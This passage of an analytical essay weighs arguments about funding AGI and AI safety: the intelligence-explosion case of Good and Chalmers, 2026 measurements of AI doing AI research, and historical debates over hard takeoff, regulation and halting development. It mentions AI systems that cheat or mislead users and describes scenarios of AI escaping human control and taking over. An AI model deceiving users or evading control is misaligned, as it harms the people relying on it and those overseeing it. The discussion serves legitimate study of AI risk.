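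Chalmers gave a more thorough answer that avoids the word "intelligence". His argument needs one ability, G, such that a system with 10% more of it can create systems with at least 10% more of it. Programming might be such an ability. The argument also needs another ability, H, that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, and that reaches any given level once G is high enough. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, both G and H explode.

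A donor who says there is no such thing as general intelligence therefore still has to explain why programming ability would not be used to produce ever better programming ability. But Chalmers also has to show that gains in programming would bring gains in science or warfare, which he called a substantive open question. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard him present the argument as a talk, complained in an article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) site that Chalmers would not define AI or its two superhuman grades. The published paper does define them, but it places the top grade as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and nobody knows how to measure that gap. Szabo's forecast about the marketplace has turned out badly, since Claude, a general-purpose model, now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code.

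Szabo called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" and a nifty way to market AI research to investors who like very risky bets. The science writer John Horgan also compared it to religion in 2008, borrowing the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". Like a religion, the idea has a coming transformation, superhuman beings, perhaps an escape from death, and a small group who saw it first. But people can believe a true thing for bad reasons. One defender replied that critics could say something similar about environmentalism or socialism, so they would have to look at the substance sooner or later.

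The comparison is still of some use to a donor. Someone who badly wants a prediction to come true is likely to overestimate its probability, so a donor who can't check an advocate's estimate of s is right to mark it down, and has reason to look for one from somebody with less at stake.

### What AI researchers thought in 2009

Goertzel's potential funders had looked for such a person at their local university. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, set up an expert panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel had 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

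Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panellists generally doubted that an intelligence explosion or a Singularity was on its way, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

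The panellists still felt that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. That fits poorly with the advice to reassure the public. If the experts did not yet have a good definition of an intelligence explosion, it's hard to see how they could be confident that one was unlikely. The interim report gives no argument for the scepticism and no count of the panellists who held it, so a reader in 2009 had to take it on authority.

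The panel had considerable authority, and a donor who relied on it to refuse the Singularity Institute was not unreasonable. But a donor who followed the panel exactly would have rejected the Institute's account of the danger and still paid for some safety research, though perhaps at a university.

Five years later, Selman said in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. In 2009 he and Horvitz had described progress in the field as "somewhat disappointing in its pace". The experts' earlier comfort seems to have depended a lot on how slowly AI was moving at the time, and less on any general reason why self-improvement must fizzle out.

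### Good's argument and Chalmers's repairs

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Chalmers's quotation omits.

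Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". It shows that the machine could design something better than itself, but not how much better. If each improvement is smaller than the one before, the machines can keep improving forever without becoming much better than the first.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a sceptic would have to say exactly which step fails. It has three premises:

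1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, AI smarter than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is, AI far smarter than any human will follow soon after that.

"Soon" means within decades, though he allowed centuries for the first premise, which concerns whether people can build AI. He supported the second premise by arguing that engineers can nearly always improve on the method that produced a technology, so a better learning algorithm or longer training should get a machine from human level to somewhat above it. He admitted exceptions. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but better sex does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer might have the same drawback, since a more faithful copy isn't a smarter one.

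The third premise depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each machine is smarter than its maker by at least a fixed step, and enough of these steps will reach any level of intelligence.

Chalmers also listed three kinds of obstacle that could prevent a Singularity. Structural obstacles would arise if human intelligence is already near the maximum, if people can't build anything smarter than themselves, or if returns diminish. Correlation obstacles would arise if the ability that keeps increasing itself doesn't increase any others. What he called defeaters would keep machines or people from using their ability to build a smarter successor. A war could interrupt the work, resources could run out, or people could decide that they didn't want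 it. He thought this last possibility, a lack of will, was the most likely.

This is a good way to organise the dispute. It also refutes the idea that intelligence peaks at human level, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum. It is a weaker answer to the worry about diminishing returns. Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But people as gifted as Turing presumably lived in earlier centuries, and none of them built a working computer. Turing could draw on a century of mathematics and electrical engineering. The example may show how much a little extra intelligence can achieve, or how much its results depend on the knowledge and technology already available.

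Twenty-six articles by philosophers, AI researchers and others responded to the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, three mild sceptics, and four who thought a Singularity likely. Only three of the seven dealt with the argument in detail. One was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as at least a certain fixed size, so the increases in his series could not shrink below that. He was logically right, but his definition doesn't show that machines would keep finding steps of that size, which is what McDermott doubted. Chalmers granted that the prospects for a full Singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was a little disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

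A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that tests the thesis well. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone believes this. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit their improvement anyway. Chalmers replied that designing AI may differ from teaching, which is plausible, since an engineer can enlarge a computer but not a pupil's brain. But that difference has to be shown, and Good's wording fits both cases equally well.

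The philosopher David Thorstad later criticised the same weak point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis depends on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that Chalmers's defence of it does not overcome the reasons for doubt.

### When growth runs away

A small model shows what the argument is about. Let A be a machine's ability and g the gain that one generation makes over the last. Let r be the ratio of each gain to the one before it:

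**next A = A × (1 + g)**
**next g = r × g**

If r is below 1, each gain is proportionally smaller than the last and ability levels off; if r is above 1, each gain is proportionally larger and ability grows without limit. Each column starts with an ability of 100 and a first gain of 10%. One column uses Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which makes r one half. The other two use r = 1 and r = 2.

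| Generation | Gains halve (r = ½) | Gains stay at 10% (r = 1) | Gains double (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 185 |
| 4 | 120 | 146 | 333 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 865 |
| 6 | 121 | 177 | 3,632 |
| 7 | 121 | 195 | 26,880 |

Ability never passes about 121 if the gains halve each generation, but it exceeds 250 times the starting level by the seventh generation if they double. All three machines improve themselves in every generation and are identical after the first, so no one can tell from an early success at self-improvement which column matches the real world.

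The middle column reaches a hundred times the starting ability after 49 generations, and whether that counts as an explosion depends on how long a generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations take 98 years. If the first takes two years and each one after it takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's old argument, all 49 take less than four years. But if every new version needs at least six months of computing to train and test, however fast its designers think, the halving stops at six months and the 49 generations take 26 and a half years. A donor could therefore accept Chalmers's proportionality thesis in full and still expect something slower than a Singularity.

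In his list, Sotala responds to people who expected gradual development mostly with arguments about speed. An AI could run on more hardware, copy itself immediately to any machine it could reach, or rewrite its own software. These are good reasons to think that AI research could go much faster if AIs did it, but weaker reasons to think that r is at or above 1. His example of self-improvement is EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb and won a tournament of a science fiction wargame with some help from its creator, Douglas Lenat. EURISKO is an odd example because it did improve itself, but no intelligence explosion followed.

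Sotala's list also answers the objection that an AI, however clever, would lack humanity's resources. He wrote that early humans had few resources too, and took over by being clever. That may be so, but it took them many thousands of years. Most of the remaining objections concern whether people could make an AI friendly, which is a separate question from whether it would undergo runaway growth. In September 2022 he added a notice that the article was "pretty outdated", since nobody even used the term "Friendly AI" anymore, and that he kept it online mostly for its historical value. He did not say that any of the answers were wrong. Some are also outdated, particularly his expectation that brain scans, nanotechnology and simulated evolution would lead the way to advanced AI.

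### AI doing AI research in 2026

For decades nobody could measure any of this, because no AI contributed much to AI research. In September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of the company's research and development Claude was doing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

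By that measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. An AI is not an ideal judge of its own maker's use of AI, but generous grading alone cannot explain such a large rise in six months.

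If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. According to The Decoder, human review of code had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, the true speed-up could be larger than 1.35.

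METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure it directly during eleven weeks at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

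The estimate of "twice as fast" is less certain than it sounds. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate. Anthropic's own figures are close to it, though. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

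The feedback that Good described exists, and it is already strong enough to matter. Anyone who refused to give because AI could never do much to improve AI was wrong, and so was anyone who treated the AAAI panel's reassurance as permanent. But nobody has measured r. One doubling of the pace can't reveal it, because it is like the first row of the table, where all three columns agree. A second measurement a year or so later would be far more informative, because it would show whether better models had sped up research by more or less than the previous ones did. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. He stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. He may turn out to be right, but he is again extrapolating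 from a short graph.

By Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI still does badly matter more than its average performance, at least until someone fixes them. Choosing what to try next might be one of those parts, and Claude is improving at it. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

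METR's evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. Chalmers's correlation obstacle could therefore still apply. An AI could keep improving at checkable research problems while its judgement about everything else lagged behind.

Hanson raised a different doubt in 1998, when he told the Extropians that there had always been far more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which they could absorb changes had long been a limit. His argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. A lab's models could improve faster and faster while hospitals and courts took years to adopt them, so there could be an explosion without a Singularity, at least for a while. How long that lasted would depend on whether the AI had to work through existing organisations. Fisher and Severini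 (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mainly about the history and future of technological change, rather than the technology. If so, another year of measurements from inside the labs will not resolve the dispute, even if it settles the value of r.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a Singularity was that people might decide to stop. When Anthropic published its measurements, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down together, and the company said it would expect the numbers to change if that happened. Chalmers had once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent such research. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first.

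## The fear that advanced AI will do harm

In October 2010 an anonymous reader told Goertzel it was good news that his AI project lacked money, because nobody had yet solved the problem of Friendly AI. The reader was worried that the project might succeed, whereas people who doubt the Singularity or think AGI is too hard to build expect a donation to be wasted.

The usual ways of winning over a donor don't work on someone who fears advanced AI. Goertzel hoped that a spectacular demonstration would bring in money, and it might have persuaded people who thought his program would never run. But a frightened donor would conclude from it that the danger was closer than it had seemed. A strong team, a low budget and a short schedule would also worry such a donor.

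In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that people who feared that advanced AI would do harm had swamped the comments under his appeal, and that others had emailed him. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

Over the years, advocates gave frightened donors four answers: other technologies would kill everyone first, somebody would build AI anyway, people learn to make AI safe by building it, and donors should pay for safety before anyone builds AI. The donor's fear is a reason to give only in the last answer.

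### Hurrying to beat nanotechnology

Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology much more than AI. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians that its first uses would be entirely destructive. He expected researchers to publish their results naively and somebody else to reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch. As precautions, he suggested making nanotechnologists work in threes, testing whether they were telling the truth, and keeping their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he thought this last measure was unlikely to happen. His main hope was "a quick kill via AI", an AI that would become powerful enough to prevent all this before it started.

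Two months later Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and his most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, so by his own estimates the AI would come too late. His most optimistic date for his own project was 2006. A donor who believed these dates had a strong reason to fund the faster schedule and little time to ask whether it was safe. One subscriber replied that people needed a space vehicle. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had a similar fallback, which was to have designs ready for space stations where some fraction of humanity could outlast a disaster.

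In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a work on how to give an AI good goals, Yudkowsky argued more carefully that AI should be developed before nanotechnology. He wrote that a Friendly AI could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to protect them from AI.

This argument can be put as a formula. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology kills everyone if it arrives before AI, and let a be the chance that AI kills everyone when it arrives. If AI comes first and goes well, it removes the other danger, so the total risk is just a. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both:

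**risk if nanotechnology comes first = n + (1 − n) × a**

The result is never smaller than a, so AI should come first as long as a stays the same. But hurrying probably raises a. Suppose n is 70%, which is roughly how pessimistic Yudkowsky was in 1999, and an AI built without haste has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Letting nanotechnology come first then carries a total risk of 76%, so a rushed AI looks safer even if it has a 75% chance of killing everyone. If n is only 1%, the total is about 21%, and rushing makes sense only if it adds less than one percentage point to the risk from AI.

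So the case for hurrying depends almost entirely on n, and Yudkowsky seems to have set n far too high. No nanotechnological war had happened by the end of 2015. One outcome can't refute a 70% forecast, but he was also wrong about how close the technology was, since nobody can build the self-copying machines he feared even in 2026. Another subscriber had warned him in 1999 that progress would be slow because even a fairly specialised molecular assembler would have more components than a space shuttle.

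In 2010 Goertzel gave a broader version of this answer that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. He suspected that unaided human minds could not cope with all the dangerous technologies on the way, and he expected AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend life. He replied, mostly joking, "you're killing my grandma" to anyone who wanted to hold AGI back because of speculative worries.

The joke contains a real argument, which can be roughly quantified. At the time, about 55 million of the world's roughly 7 billion people died each year, or 0.8%. Even on the very generous assumption that AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, and counting only people already alive, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and said he had no strong sense of the odds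 that a rapidly self-improving AGI would turn out well. Someone that unsure can't rule out that a year of extra care would save more lives than it lost.

### Somebody will build it anyway

Donors who fear AI may think that nobody should build AGI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up several dangerous technologies in *Wired* in April 2000. Yudkowsky replied that Joy's "we" assumed a unity that humanity does not have. Yudkowsky argued that even if the United States and most other countries turned against AI, computers would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the policy, then smaller groups, then a lone hacker. He wanted to see a trial run, such as a world without nuclear weapons, before he believed in a worldwide retreat from computing.

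He thought the wish for a ban came partly from treating all existential risks as equally unacceptable. People who think this way may reject a plan with a 20% risk of disaster in favor of one with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The second plan sounds safer but has an 85.5% chance of ending in disaster.

Yudkowsky also argued that waiting makes the problem worse. More computing power makes AI easier to build, because brute force can partly replace understanding, but it doesn't make Friendliness easier to achieve. Each year of delay would therefore allow less thoughtful people to compete to build AI. He expected Friendliness to need at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. But if computing power became extremely abundant, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a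 hundred, because one of the hundred would cheat.

So far, no lone hacker has built advanced AI. Training the most capable models takes data centres that cost billions of dollars, and only a few companies can afford them, so enforcing an agreement to stop would mean monitoring far fewer builders than Yudkowsky expected. But he had a point about falling costs, because the same training will be cheaper in ten years, and a ban that lasted that long would have to keep getting stricter.

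Even if somebody is bound to build AGI, a donor shouldn't automatically pay a well-intentioned team to be first. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful team has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a careless team has a 50% chance. A gift that raises the careful team's chance of winning by one percentage point cuts the total risk by 0.3 points. But if the gift also makes rivals hurry, and this adds 0.4 points to the risk whoever wins, the net effect is to raise the total risk by 0.1 points. A donor needs to estimate both effects, but advocates usually discussed only the good one. Nearly every team also believes it is the careful one, which makes the donor's decision harder.

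By 2008 Yudkowsky had rejected this answer. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he admitted having argued that projects with no interest in Friendly AI would overtake anyone who stopped to work on safety. He had come to think that AGI researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them but found it very hard to imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. Being the best project available was no protection, he wrote, because doing better than other projects did not make a project safe.

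Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He expected that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that finished the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Both had a point. Losing the race could leave the future to a careless team, but winning it would not help if the careful team also failed to make its AI safe.

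### Hibbard asks who will own it

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the Institute was worrying about the wrong people. He thought the companies and governments that owned the most powerful AIs, not researchers, would decide what those AIs valued, and would choose profit or political and military power. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks, and to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. A researcher with a breakthrough would publish it, sell it or make it for an employer, or a government might seize it, as he said governments had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. He thought only a strong public movement could force through regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development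 and enforce the rules.

The Institute had taken nearly the opposite view. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wanted supporters to be ready to fight AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or even China. A year later he wrote that the leading projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right, and that any rules Congress passed would be unworkable.

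Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard the next day that few people want to destroy the world, so the problem was people doing it by accident. A company that tried to build a superhuman AI devoted to its profits would not get rich, because the AI would not do what the company thought it had asked for. People who fought over which values to give it were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Yudkowsky said that Hibbard was imagining AI as an ordinary technology that improved gradually in many hands, whereas his own worry was a single AI that rapidly improved itself. He added that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale.

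The argument went on for weeks. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and that he didn't claim to know exactly how to regulate it. He later produced a draft at the Institute's request. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy had "known bugs", which would be fatal in a Singularity. Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for ordinary people.

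They were partly arguing about different dangers. Yudkowsky was right that a law telling companies to control a superhuman AI achieves nothing if nobody knows how to control one. But his reply gave a donor no reason to think that the people who understood the problem would be the ones in charge. Hibbard (2006) raised this problem three years later in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the Institute meant to build AI before everyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If it did not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce its design except through governments.

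Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. Large companies run the leading models, on hardware that costs as much as he predicted, and more than a billion people use them. Events have also supported his expectation that governments would have to be involved. Yudkowsky himself called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for governments to shut down the training of the most powerful models, which is much more regulation than Hibbard asked for.

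### Learning safety by building

Goertzel didn't believe anyone could work out how to make AGI safe without some AGI to study. He wanted to build early systems first, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these systems behaved, ethically as well as intellectually, and develop a theory from what they found. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, to pause, or to build what he called an "AGI Nanny".

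An archived version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes the Nanny as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would protect people from dangers like nanotechnology and hold back other AIs until somebody had solved the safety problem. This is unlikely to reassure a donor who fears AI. A machine that can watch everyone and stop anyone from building a rival would be disastrous if its goals were even slightly wrong, so people would need to solve much of the safety problem before they could safely switch it on.

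The rest of Goertzel's plan follows the way engineers normally make things safe, which works as long as people survive their mistakes. Aircraft became safer because investigators could study crashes. If an early AGI could suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, there might be no one left to study what went wrong. So the plan is much safer than theorising in advance if each round of self-improvement brings smaller gains, but if the gains grow, it could fail at the first serious mistake.

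Experience since then supports the first half of Goertzel's plan. Much of what researchers know about how AI systems cheat, mislead their users or misread instructions comes from models that companies built and tested. For the second half, he expected people to stop at some stage and choose their next step based on what they had learned, but nobody is responsible for making them stop, and the companies went straight on to larger models.

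### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's name for the view behind the angry comments was the Institute's "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He had looked for a clear argument for it and not found one, so he put together his own from things that people around the Institute had told him. It had four premises:

1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
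2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself enormously and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design will very probably produce something that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

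Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and disagreed with the others. He wrote that human values were probably fairly robust, because they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but only after an AGI had obviously become as capable as a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that level to be gradual. He thought nobody could estimate what would follow a hard takeoff until they had experimented with early systems.

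He also argued that the first premise was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He recalled that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, in a 2010 guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University, told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the odds for a random mind. He replied that he wanted to build a roughly human-like mind with friendly-looking goals and bring it up with care. Salamon then fell back on saying that some risk remained and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

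Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, resumed the dispute after Luke Muehlhauser had become the Institute's executive director. Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was only a widely shared intuition. Muehlhauser came close to admitting this. He said that the idea was commonly held at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details. He also shared Goertzel's frustration at being told to read all of LessWrong.

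This answer was honest, but awkward for a charity that had spent years raising money by warning of the danger. Donors had given money on the basis of a conclusion whose full argument nobody had written down. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave a long version of that argument in 2014.

The two men disagreed more deeply about whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Goertzel's example was an AI that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He felt that this goal was out of harmony with the cosmos, and that a mind in close contact with the world would drift away from it. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with this goal would see that changing it would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses, and so would have a reason to keep it. Goertzel doubted that any real machine would be driven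 so completely by an explicit goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but pointed out that the Institute didn't have one either.

Readers on LessWrong had already argued about a more practical reason for optimism. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), the site's thread about the Scary Idea post, one reader claimed that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI without it would lose the benefits of cooperating with people indefinitely. Someone asked how much empathy this reader had for an *E. coli* bacterium, and the answer was none. Another reader brought up comparative advantage, the economists' finding that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Others replied that this finding assumes you can't take your trading partner apart and make a more productive one from the pieces. Comparative advantage therefore shows that an AI would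 do better to trade with people than to ignore them, but not that trading with them is better than replacing them.

Goertzel was right that nobody had shown harm to be "almost certain", but a donor needs much less than that to refuse. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 30% chance that a hard takeoff goes wrong. The probability of disaster is then 9%. That is far from certain, but few people would board a plane that had a 9% chance of crashing. Goertzel observed that people need only a rough intuition to start a project but a very strong argument to ban someone else's. Declining to donate is much closer to not starting a project than to banning one. Falling back on "better safe than sorry", which annoyed him, was a poor defence of what Salamon had told his students, but it was a good enough reason not to donate.

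### Paying for safety first

After late 2002, Yudkowsky more or less agreed with donors who feared advanced AI. He compared building AGI to walking over ground that might hide a landmine. In 2008 he wrote that there are always clever reasons to take the next step, but that they seem much less clever after the mine explodes. In his view, the only safe rule was to stay put until he knew the ground was safe. The Institute therefore asked for money to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anyone wrote the AI itself.

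Legg and Goertzel both saw problems with this answer. Legg warned that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things. Goertzel doubted that safety could be proved. A proof about a computer program depends on assumptions about the physical world, which physicists revise from time to time. The proof would also require turning "be good to people" into a precise mathematical goal, and he thought human values were too fuzzy and changeable for that. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

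Goertzel's doubts are less comforting than he seems to have thought. If nobody can prove that an AGI is safe, the Institute's research programme was hopeless, and donors had good reason not to fund it. But AGI is no safer to build if such a proof is impossible. A donor who accepted both the Scary Idea and Goertzel's doubts would have to conclude that people should not build AGI, and could fund only efforts to persuade them not to. Karnofsky raised a different worry in 2012, arguing that an AI built to the Institute's plan might itself be dangerous.

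### When safety money helps the builders

Money given for AI safety can also do harm if it speeds up the people building advanced AI. The Singularity Institute openly put money toward building AI when it backed Goertzel's OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel says the support dwindled after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the Institute's head.

The best-known case, and a much larger one, is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a say in how a leading lab handled safety, and less from the extra research the money would fund. It also disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and people at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei.

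The blogger Benjamin Hoffman made the sharpest criticism that year, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The grant was only about 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman argued, against those who thought this made the seat a bargain, that OpenAI barely needed the money and so must have been getting something else in return. The obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's good name, which he expected would lead people worried about AI to see OpenAI as a responsible place to work or give.

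The effect of this endorsement is unclear. OpenAI would have had plenty of money without the grant, so the $30 million probably did little to speed it up. There is also little sign that Open Philanthropy gained the influence it hoped for. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which still included people concerned about safety, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In that crisis, the staff and investors had more power than the board.

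Safety research can also speed up AI development when it succeeds. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw it partly as safety work, because it lets people teach a goal that they can't write down. Five years later OpenAI used a descendant of the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make ChatGPT helpful enough for the general public. ChatGPT's success set off a rush of investment in AI.

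In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the research by arguing that companies would have found something similar before long, so his work had brought commercial AI forward only a little. He also thought that holding back a useful method would have let unused potential build up, making progress come later and more abruptly. The first argument is convincing for a method as natural as this one. The second is more of a guess, because it depends on people using the earlier warning well. A donor can therefore ask how much each safety project would help someone who only wanted a better product. Testing for dangerous abilities, for example, probably helps such a person less than making models follow instructions.

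### Anthropic, MIRI and the argument over stopping

Anthropic combines several of the old answers. Amodei and others who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, reasoning that powerful AI was coming anyway, that people who cared about safety should be among the leaders, and that they needed the most capable models to study them. It has published a lot of safety research, but it has also become one of the fastest AI builders in the world, which is what Goertzel's anonymous reader feared.

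Whether the world would be safer without Anthropic depends on who would have taken its place and how much its rivals have sped up to keep pace with it, and nobody has good figures for either.

Amodei doesn't deny the danger, and in September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down together. That would remove one weakness of the argument that "somebody will build it anyway", because a careful company can slow down without falling behind if every lab does the same. But a slowdown makes AI safe only if researchers can solve the problem in the extra time.

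MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, no longer expects safety research to be ready in time. It has concluded that if companies keep developing AI towards superhuman ability, the default result is human extinction. Since 2024 it has put most of its effort into persuading the public and governments to agree on an international halt. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation, wrote in 2001 that he saw no possible means of giving up AI, but MIRI now asks donors to help bring about a halt. He and his colleagues came to think that everything else was less likely to work, not that a halt would be easy.

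A donor can accept MIRI's estimate of the danger and still doubt that a charity can bring about a treaty, which is a doubt about d. But MIRI's current request no longer has the fault that worried critics of the OpenAI grant, because campaigning for a halt gives AI developers very little they can use.

### Harms that have already arrived

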